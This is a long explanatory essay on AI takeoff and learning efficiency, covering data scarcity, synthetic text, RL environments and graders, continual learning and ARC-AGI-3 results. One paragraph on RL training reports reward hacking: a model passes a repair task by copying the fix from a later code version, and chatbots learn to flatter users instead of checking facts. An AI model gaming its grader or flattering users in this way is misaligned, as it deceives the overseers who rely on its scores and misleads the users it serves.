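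A few billion bits can still describe a very good learner. The essay *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) estimates that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of decisions optimised by evolution, and doubts that any language model's design comes close. On this view, evolution helps explain why people need so little data, but it supplied a method of learning rather than a store of knowledge. Such a method would fit on a cheap memory card. This matters for takeoff because if researchers or AI systems found one as good, the amount of experience needed in many fields could drop suddenly. We can't infer from the size of the genome how long that search would take.

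Patel adds that evolution can't explain why models still need so many examples after pretraining. If trillions of tokens merely bring a model level with a newborn, the pretrained model should then learn further skills with as little teaching as a person needs. A programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but developers still pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill a model learns.

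Another objection is that people learn mostly from their senses, so counting words understates how much data they learn from. Patel points out that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else, although they miss much of the sensory data. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading may also take in far fewer than 200 million words.

This shows that no single sense is essential, but not that a mind could do without all of them. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and hears people talk about what is happening in the room. Deaf children who get neither speech they can follow nor a sign language in their first years often have lasting difficulties with language. Sensory experience may well explain some of human efficiency, but even counting all of it, the model has used at least a hundred times more data than a person.

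*35 Thoughts* raises the related puzzle of how models remember far more facts than any person with far fewer connections than a human brain. It suggests that they might store knowledge more shallowly, which takes less space but makes the knowledge harder to apply in new situations. That would explain why they need so many examples. However, the essay dates from August 2025, when it could still describe models as solving hard mathematics mostly by brute force or with obscure theorems. After the proofs of 2026, shallow storage can't be much of an obstacle to original work in mathematics, though it may be one in other fields.

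### Whether the inefficiency matters

A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would be old before finishing. A model can read it in one training run, and its developer can then sell copies of the trained model. Patel therefore argues that training can be extremely inefficient and still be profitable, because its cost is spread over billions of sessions. If a training run cost a billion dollars and the model served ten billion sessions, training would add ten cents to the cost of each session.

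This works for common tasks. Thousands of accountants do nearly the same thing every month, so there are plenty of examples and customers. It works less well for a job that differs each time, such as finding out why one particular factory keeps producing faulty parts. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, involve problems like this every day. A developer would have to collect a great deal of data for each of these problems and would use it very few times, and sometimes the data does not exist.

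The cost argument therefore gives more reason to expect large revenues than a fast takeoff. A superintelligence must do well at nearly all cognitive work, including work that has left few records. If something has happened only twice, developers can't buy a thousand past examples of it, even though they can buy more computing power within months.

### When the text runs short

The supply of human text is also limited. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the stock of usable public text was equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and the benefit of training on the same text several times. They gave an 80% chance that developers would use the full stock between 2026 and 2032. If developers trained compute-optimally, they would reach the limit in about 2028. They would reach it in 2027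 with fivefold overtraining, and in 2025 with hundredfold overtraining.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a much lower figure of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, and describes training sets as approaching that limit. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues also estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and expected it to run out by 2024. They raised the estimate after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and papers, and that models could usefully train on the same text more than once. So the lower figure probably understates how much text developers can use.

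The date when training text runs out depends little on how much text there is. Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper cites estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the amount of web text grows by 3%. Under the Chinchilla law, the best amount of training data rises with roughly the square root of computing power, so it doubles each year. At that rate, ten times more text would last only about three years longer.

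Developers can continue for a while by training larger models on the same text. In a simple calculation, Villalobos and colleagues found that the gains level off at the equivalent of about a hundredfold increase in computing power. As in the worked example, that increase would normally call for ten times the data, so even unlimited model size makes up for only a roughly tenfold shortage of data.

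Text is becoming scarce about when people expected, but AI progress has not stopped. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly with data that models generate, mostly through reinforcement learning, by acting in simulations and in the real world.

### Text that models write

One way to get more text is to have models write it, but rare knowledge can disappear in the process. Suppose one document in a million mentions an unusual symptom. A model learns from these documents and writes a million new ones for its successor. Even if it mentions the symptom at exactly the right rate, there is a 37% chance that none of the new documents will include it, and a successor that never reads about the symptom can't pass it on. Researchers call the result model collapse. Studies that *RePro* (2025) reviews found that models degenerated rapidly when each learned from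 its predecessor's output, and linked this to the loss of rare knowledge.

Some AI-generated text will get into training sets whether developers want it or not. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites one study in which 74% of newly published web pages contained some AI-generated material, and another which estimated that 30–40% of the active web is synthetic. Developers still have older archives, so the problem is worst for knowledge of recent events.

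Collapse is avoidable if the model also keeps training on the original text. In their 2025 experiments, Kim and colleagues had a small model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the generated text and the real text. The new model predicted real text better than the first model did, even though the first model's only source of information was that same real text. This is probably because any single training run picks up only some of the patterns in its data, and the new model combines the patterns the first model learned with those it learns directly from the real text.

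Rewriting training text also helps a model learn more from limited data. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) started with 200 million tokens of web text and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite every document up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia. A small model trained on the mixture of original and rewritten text did as well as one trained on 1.48 times as much real text, though the benefit seemed to level off at 32 versions. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations of how each piece led to the next raised the figure to 1.80 times.

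The rewriting model had been trained on trillions of tokens, so some of its knowledge may have leaked into the results. The researchers argue that this doesn't fully explain them, but they lacked the resources to train a capable rewriter from scratch on the same limited text.

Synthetic text is most useful where a computer can check it. In mathematics and programming, a model can propose many solutions and keep the correct ones, which adds information that its training data did not contain. Paraphrasing a history book adds no historical information and repeats any errors in the book.

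### Getting more from the same text

When text was plentiful, developers had little reason to use it sparingly. That has changed, and small experiments in 2025 and 2026 quickly made large gains in data efficiency. In 2025, Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens, which is about as much language as Patel's eighteen-year-old has encountered.

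To limit memorisation, the researchers first used weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step and so discourages a model from fitting accidents of its training text. Their largest models did best with about 30 times the usual amount. They also trained several models independently and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. Extrapolating to unlimited size and number of models, they estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two changes combined. For the best ensemble they actually built, the figure was 3.75 times. A single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement.

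In another test, a pretrained model was given additional training on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens of this text did slightly better than the standard procedure did with 73 billion.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with 100 million tokens. Their program saved many versions of a model at different points in training, had each version learn partly from the one before, and combined the best ones. After 960 passes through the text in total, the combination matched an ordinary model trained on 12.9 times as much text. Measured by average score on three sets of test questions, the gain in data efficiency was 16-fold.

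A 13-fold gain is large for a problem that few people had worked on. On a logarithmic scale, it closes nearly a quarter of the 50,000-fold gap. But the starting point was low, and the best q0 system scored 49% on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice school science test on which guessing would score about 25%. Patel estimates that a child has encountered this much language by age nine. A nine-year-old might not do any better on the test, but can hold a conversation, learn a new game from a brief explanation and tell when an adult is joking.

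It is also uncertain whether such gains will carry over to the largest models. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and predicted that the advantage of their methods would persist with more data. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, studied repeating and paraphrasing training text for models of up to 600 million parameters. Both could substitute for fresh text, but with diminishing returns and less benefit to larger models. By contrast, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that ensembling and heavy regularisation, such as weight decay, continue to help well past the point where a model trained in the ordinary way starts to memorise its data.

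The BabyLM Challenge, held annually since 2023, bases its data limits on how many words a child hears. Entrants train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Computing power is not limited, but the rules described in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) allow no more than ten passes through the text. In the 2025 round, the winning model in the 10-million-word track for language tasks learned by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words with next-word prediction. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese for the 2026 round.

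*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the competition concentrates on grammar. Success in it is good evidence that a neural network can learn much of a language's structure from text with about as many words as a child hears. It is weaker evidence that a network could learn medicine or engineering from so little text, because those fields require many separate facts, each of which may appear only a few times.

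Patel doubts that sample efficiency has improved much in recent years, and thinks that most progress has come from more and better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), which Patel co-wrote, tested this by combining each year's published training methods from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public datasets, and concluded that data accounted for most of the progress. The models were small, so the balance could differ at the frontier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may explain most of what people usually call algorithmic progress. If so, models' competence has improved much faster than their sample efficiency.

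A real improvement in learning could have a sudden effect, because computers already process text so fast. If a developer's computers get through 30 trillion tokens in 90 days, they can process 200 million tokens, roughly the reading and conversation of a childhood, in less than a minute, and make 960 passes through them in about 14 hours. A system that learned from language as efficiently as a person could therefore cover that material in a day.

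## Training by expert example and by graded trial

No current model learns that efficiently. Developers therefore teach practical skills separately, with worked examples from human experts and large numbers of graded attempts.

### How a model learns to make slides

ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slide presentations. The model's training data contains plenty of advice about slides, but people seldom record the clicks and corrections that go into making them.

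The developer goes to a data company, which hires people who make slides for a living, such as management consultants and designers. Some of them produce good presentations for the model to imitate in supervised fine-tuning. Others write a rubric that lists what makes a presentation good, such as legible text and charts that support the argument. Engineers then build the RL environment, which consists of a copy of PowerPoint that the model can operate, a set of requests from imaginary clients, and a grader. The grader is often another model that marks each presentation against the rubric.

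The model attempts each request many times. Most of its early presentations are poor, but some are better than others. A common algorithm called GRPO compares each attempt's score with the average for that request and reinforces the attempts that score above that average. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that request.

Training by graded trial limits how hard a task can be. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at data companies and AI developers for Epoch AI, found that developers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, slightly more than half of 64-attempt batches will contain no successes. Developers may drop a task once the model passes about 70% of the time and move on to tasks that used to be too hard.

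A model trained with a bad grader learns the wrong skill. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well without doing the work. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. For example, a model asked to repair a program might look up the finished repair in a later version of the code. *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge, describes a milder form, in which chatbots that learn from people's preferences between answers are prone to pick up tricks, such as telling users that they have made an excellent point, instead of learning to check facts.

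Programming needs less expert labour because companies' code archives already contain thousands of bugs and engineers' fixes for them. A data company can buy an archive, restore a program to its state before a fix, and test whether the model can fix the bug.

### Experts, tasks and money

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) describes a writer who lost her work to AI and joined a project at Mercor, a large data company, where several hundred people were already working on it. They wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made each answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. 科技迷M reports that about 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the model then makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task.

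Barber and Denain's interviewees gave the prices below for tasks and for a good copy of Slack. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate of the computing cost from Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, and a price for website copies from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The price of internal company data comes from the start-up Micro1, as Inc. Russia reports.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
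| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| One very complex software task (rare) | $20,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | about $2,400 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Internal messages and files of a medium-sized company | $100,000 to $2 million |

A cheap task can end up costing the developer more, because the computing power used to train on it may cost more than the task itself and is wasted if the grader is faulty.

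Spending has grown quickly. In November 2026 Mercor's sales reached an annual rate of $3 billion, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. The consultancy Gartner put spending on AI data across the whole market at less than $1 billion in 2025, although Surge AI, a Mercor competitor, reportedly had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024 alone. Gartner may be using a narrower definition. Computing power costs more. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026.

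### How much a score can teach

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass or fail therefore carries at most one bit, whether the attempt took a second or a month. If the result was predictable, it carries less. For a model that passes a fraction *p* of the time, the average information per attempt is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

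An essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast uses this formula to compare RL with next-word prediction. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, each attempt yields 0.08 bits of information on average. The success yields 6.6 bits, but each of the 99 failures yields only about 0.01 bits because the model was almost certain to fail.

Next-word prediction gives the model the correct answer every time, which provides −log₂ *p* bits of information, where *p* is the probability the model had assigned to that answer. For example, after "The sky is", pretraining shows the model that the next word is "blue". With RL, the model might guess "halcyon", learn only that this is wrong, and have to try again from about 100,000 possible tokens.

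| Chance of the right answer | Bits from a pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |

The table leaves out the length of an attempt, which Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, included in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Ord estimated that a model gains up to about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining. In RL, the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 produced more than 10,000 tokens before receiving a score, and a software task of an hour or two might take a million tokens. Ord concluded that RL provides between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same amount of compute.

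These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord acknowledged that they may matter less than they seem to. A grader can give partial credit, which carries more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a repair worked is more useful to a programmer than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge builds on this last point in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few hundred or thousand training steps, and sometimes produces large gains in ten. In practice, it also works better than training a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token, even though that gives the model more bits to learn from. Millidge suggests that predicting every token buries the useful information in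 irrelevant detail, whereas a pass or fail grade contains only information about success at the task.

This also explains RL's limits. A few bits can adjust a model that can already almost do the task, but they could never teach it English. Before RL, developers often give a model more ordinary training on records of similar work, so that at least some of its attempts succeed. Millidge also expects the gains to be narrow, because a score for one kind of task contains no information about others.

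### What it costs to scale RL

Ord also estimated how much models improve when developers use more computing power for RL. He drew on OpenAI's charts of how its early reasoning models, o1 and o3, scored on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Raising the score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times more computing power if the model used it to think for longer about each question. It took about 10,000 times more if OpenAI used it for RL instead, which is twice as large an increase on a logarithmic scale.

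GPT-3 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 100 times more than GPT-3. Earlier studies had found that thinking time would have to rise about 1,000-fold to match the improvement from one such step. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking time, so Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimated that RL compute would have to rise a millionfold.

Scaling up RL looked cheap at first because developers started with so little of it. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the cost of pretraining adds only 9% to the total training cost. But once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025. A further millionfold increase would take five years of the world's electricity. Ord concluded in October 2025 that cheap progress from RL was nearly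 over, with perhaps one more tenfold increase to come.

Models have improved a great deal since then, especially in research mathematics, and much of the improvement came from post-training. According to ChinaTalk, new releases within a generation, such as GPT-5.6 after GPT-5.5, share a pretrained base model, and all their gains come from later training. No developer could have increased its computing power a millionfold in a year, so better tasks, methods and base models probably account for most of the improvement. Ord's estimate holds these fixed and was based largely on one company's early models. It is better read as the computing power needed to repeat the 2025 recipe on a larger scale than as a limit on RL.

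### Checking results and repeating attempts

RL has worked best where a computer can check the result and the model can easily retry from the same starting point. Go meets both conditions. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. A person playing one-hour games day and night would need more than 500 years to play that many.

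Every game began from the same empty board, and the rules determined the winner. Because its opponent was always equally strong, AlphaGo Zero won about half its games, so each result carried close to one bit of information. It also learned from every move. Before moving, it searched through many possible continuations, and training shifted its first guesses towards the moves that the search favoured.

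A programming task can come close to this. Engineers can put a faulty program in a sealed software container, make a thousand identical copies and let the model try a different repair in each.

Ordinary websites are harder to practise on. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why models had learned to use websites so much more slowly than they learned to program, when it is easy to check whether an order went through. One reason is that Amazon would detect and block a thousand copies of a model practising the same purchase. Developers can build copies of websites, but this takes a lot of labour, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees complained that many of the copies on sale are too buggy to be useful. Patel mentions other possible causes, including a shortage of good images and video in pretraining.

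Patel expected computer use to improve quickly once AI could build accurate copies itself, and it has improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. According to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), these figures come from the test's offline portion, so they are better evidence of skill in a controlled setting than on live websites that change without warning.

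In other fields, nobody can build an accurate copy. Patel's examples include winning an election, winning a court case and trading profitably for a day. The result may take months or years, and a campaign manager can't rerun the election with one speech changed to find out whether the speech mattered.

Data companies are building simulations of professional work. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation* describes how a data company named Turing created Cirrus Sleep, an imaginary pillow manufacturer with financial records, staff disputes and office gossip. Another simulation concerns a lawsuit over a death in an assisted-living home and includes more than 100 invented documents. A model can practise legal research on this case as often as its developer likes, but it will learn how to persuade a jury only as well as the simulation's designers understand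 juries.

### Learning to do long tasks

Training AI to do long tasks once seemed likely to take an enormous amount of computing power. In the 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the computing power needed to train a transformative AI. Her estimate depended partly on the "effective horizon length", which is how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be years for running a company.

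The formula was

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, where subjective time is the time a person would take to go through the same experience. *H* is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* × *P*^α is the number of samples the model needs, where *K* and α are constants. Training compute is proportional to *H*, so a horizon of one hour requires 3,600 times as much compute as a horizon of one second, and a horizon of one month requires 2.6 million times as much. Cotra considered values of *H* up to a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

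Developers avoided most of this computation by training in stages. Models got most of their knowledge from next-word prediction, with a horizon of about a second, and needed far fewer samples of longer work. Training on 100,000 long tasks, with 64 attempts at each and a million tokens per attempt, would take 6.4 trillion tokens, less than leading models use in pretraining. If each of 10 trillion pretraining samples had needed a million tokens, the total would have been more than a million times larger. Cotra gave some weight to the possibility that short-horizon training would be enough for most of what a model had to learn. It has produced substantial progress in software, where public models can now finish some tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day.

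Other long tasks may be harder to learn. A programmer can run tests every few minutes, so even a week-long software project provides plenty of early feedback. Ord quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman's objection that a model managing month-long projects might get one bit of learning a month. The model could still do well if skill at short tasks carried over to long ones. Patel doubts that it carries over well, citing a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models may get worse on inputs longer than those they trained on. But Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and a model might have trouble with long inputs for reasons unrelated to its ability to plan.

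### Tacit knowledge and the field-by-field view

If skills carry over poorly, developers will have to train models for each field separately. The economist David Hugh-Jones made this argument in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025). He thinks neural networks can probably learn to do anything people can, but that much of what a professional knows is tacit, an idea he takes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Next-word prediction captures some of this knowledge but probably misses most of it, so models will need reinforcement learning, which requires data for each task.

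People don't transfer such skills easily either. A good lawyer would need years to become a good doctor, and Hugh-Jones asks how much a town planner in Leeds would have to learn to do the same job in Bristol. He expects AI to master one field after another in a "slow grind", even if its general reasoning is already superhuman. He distinguishes "cognitive AGI", which can reason and learn as well as a person, from "economic AGI", which can do every job as well as a person. The takeoff would include the time between reaching the first and reaching the second.

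Hugh-Jones supported the argument by saying that RL made up 1% or less of training. That figure was already out of date for Grok 4, and the industry has since spent billions of dollars on the task-specific data he said was missing. But the need for so much of this data supports his view that practical skills don't simply follow from wide reading.

Earlier RL systems could apply almost nothing they learned to other tasks. Ord recalls that training a DeepMind system on one Atari game usually made it worse at learning another, and that DeepMind's superhuman Go program could not have played noughts and crosses. Language models start with much broader knowledge to build on, but one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that training on mathematics tasks, which are easy to make, doesn't improve other abilities as much as developers would like.

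The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. OpenAI sells a version of GPT-6.2 Astra for lawyers, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that it did better at legal work than the general model. However, the general model's pass rate on the same legal test was more than twice that of Claude Fable 5.2, so choosing the better general model would have helped a lawyer more than many specialised products could. The specialised version may also have done better because of its instructions and tools rather than further training.

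A test at Epoch AI fits Hugh-Jones's view better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. An organisation's standards are partly tacit, and a new employee with excellent qualifications might also fall short in the first week.

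Researchers who train models disagree more about how far skills transfer than about whether they do. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge said that RL already produces some general improvement. But when Patel asked what technical problem might prevent superintelligence by 2036, Millidge named a failure to generalise, in which models become extremely good at anything people put into an environment but remain worse at real work, though he thought this unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, agreed that this was the main risk and added that a model's weakest skills hold back the rest. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive if its judgement is poor.

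Even if transfer stays weak, separate teams could prepare training for many occupations at once. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations and a model needs 10,000 tasks for each. If each task costs $2,000, plus $2,400 for the computing power to train on it, the total is $44 billion, a little over twice OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026. The preparation might still take several years, because Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts are fairly easy to find but that managing them and checking their work is difficult.

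AI can increasingly do this preparation too. ChinaTalk notes that environments lose value as models improve, because a developer might eventually use GPT-6 Astra to build an environment for making slides. Models good at programming can copy software and invent realistic files, and AGI by definition could do this at least as well as today's engineers. Grading is harder to automate when the model doesn't yet know what good work looks like. An expert who can't explain what makes a negotiation go well can still say which of two negotiators did better, but someone has to ask the expert. For some decisions, even the expert has to wait for the result before judging.

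That leaves the knowledge that differs from one workplace to the next, which data companies have started to buy. Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion within a year on companies' internal data. It can turn a company's records up to a certain date into a simulation in which a model practises the work that came next. But there are millions of workplaces, and each one keeps changing after its data is sold. A human planner who moves from Leeds to Bristol doesn't need a simulation of the new office, because most of their skills still apply and colleagues will explain what is different.

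## Learning on the job and sharing it between copies

A deployed model with fixed weights needs the same explanations on its hundredth day as on its first, unless someone has kept notes for it. A planner who moves to Bristol, by contrast, asks colleagues far fewer questions by the third month than in the first week.

### Why models don't improve with use

Developers mostly don't let a model's weights change as people use it, because training a neural network on something new can wreck what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer.

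A network with only two weights shows why learning a new answer can spoil an old one. It multiplies its first input by one weight and its second input by the other, then adds the results. Both weights are 1, so it correctly answers 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1. If it then learns to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0, training raises the first weight to 3, and the network now answers 4 to the old question. Weights of 3 and −1 would answer both questions correctly, and training on both together would find them. Training on the new question alone leaves the second weight unchanged, because the second input is 0 and the weight has no effect on the answer.

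A large model has the same problem with trillions of old examples. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing some old data with the new, or by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites findings that forgetting grows with how far an update moves the model, and that low-rank updates move it less. But an article in *Transformer* compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can adjust the recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Using a larger model may not help, since *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting in language models gets worse with size.

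Human brains largely avoid the problem. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in fairly separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly. Language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus.

Even without forgetting, developers would have reasons to be careful about letting deployed models keep learning. Malicious users could teach a model racism if it learned from every conversation. Customers and inspectors also test and approve a particular set of weights, and *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is losing those approvals, not the computing time. It proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file.

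### Long contexts, notes and retraining

A model might be able to learn a job without changing its weights if its context window, the text it can take in at once, were long enough. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become useful, so perhaps a developer could fit those six months into the window. Patel makes this case in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on job learning, then argues against it.

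Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, the language alone comes to about 2.6 million tokens, a little more than the context windows of one to two million tokens that Transformer describes. Video of what the employee saw, at 30 tokens a second, would add more than 100 million. A context window may soon be able to hold the language, but it is a long way from holding the video too.

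Patel objects that a record which grows with every task and user doesn't scale. People compress what they learn, and he thinks this helps them generalise. A few people can recall random tables of numbers years later, much as a model can recall its context, but most good employees can't and don't need to.

Written memory is a cheaper way to learn on the job. A program stores notes outside the model, searches them when a new task arrives and adds the relevant ones to the context. Claude remembers earlier chats this way. It works well for facts, such as which client hates phone calls, but less well for tacit knowledge, because a note on how to calm an angry client is not much more useful than a book chapter the model has already read on the subject.

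The remaining substitute is to collect records of a model's work and add them to the next round of training. This puts the lessons in the weights, and mixing in older data limits forgetting. The wait for a new version has become quite short. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of test scores, lists new OpenAI models on 2 September, 29 September and 17 November 2026. But a new version does not necessarily include lessons from users' work. Patel estimates that 30–50% of a leading developer's computing power goes to serving users, and complains that this work does almost nothing to improve the model. He compares current models to a brilliant graduate student whose teachers assign ever more case studies but never allow an internship.

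### Changing the weights during use

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods of learning from a stream of new experience, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One method, GEPA, rewrites the model's instructions after reviewing its attempts, without changing the weights. Another, SDFT, trains the weights on new examples while keeping the model's answers close to those of its previous version. A third, GRPO, is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers also use to train models before release.

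The researchers taught the model to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, and then to answer biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved the financial score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

SDFT did badly on the next test, which used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GRPO was the only weight-changing method that learned the changes without losing the other facts, and even its average gain was just 1.6 points.

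The researchers also asked the model to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days. The report is only weak evidence, so a good prediction often turns out wrong. SDFT reached about 62% on later years, but GRPO got worse, probably because it reinforced lucky guesses.

An ordinary job involves all three kinds of learning. An office worker has to pick up new software, remember that the head of purchasing has changed, and slowly develop a sense of which customers will pay late. No method in the study could do all three kinds, although a larger model might do better.

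*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* reports some encouraging results. Training on varied examples of a new fact, instead of one repeated sentence, helped models use the fact to answer unfamiliar questions. Some forgetting was also only partial, because a model that had stopped giving the right answer could still show a trace of the fact in the probabilities it assigned.

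Other designs keep new learning separate from old. Google's Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network that changes its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. *CLaaS* updates a model from feedback on its work in deployment and also trains it on stored experiences from earlier work.

Feedback is a problem for all of these methods, since few jobs have a ready-made way to score the work. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever suggested that AI could make more use of value functions, which estimate during a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, can learn from the mistake without finishing the game. He thought human emotions might play a similar role, and recalled a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible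 financial decisions. A good value function would let an AI learn from a long project before finishing it, though someone would have to train the value function too.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, provides the clearest measurements of how quickly models learn something unfamiliar. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games' design.

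Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and the difference between inside and outside. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. People can finish most games in a few minutes. According to *Schema* (2026), the foundation published 25 of the games and keeps 110 for its own tests and competitions.

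The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Thinking is free, and only moves that affect the game count. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores

the smaller of 1 and (*h*/*a*)²

on that level, and later levels carry more weight. An AI that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 therefore gets 1%, not 10%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that *h* came from the second-best of ten people playing a game for the first time.

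At the launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest of the leading models, with 0.37%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. By November, three companies had models that scored above 97%.

Much of the improvement came from better memory between moves. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setup that also keeps the model's reasoning from earlier moves and summarises old material when the context fills up. The foundation now tests models in both setups. The standard scores below for Gemini 4 Argon and the two November models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

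| Model | Standard setup | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

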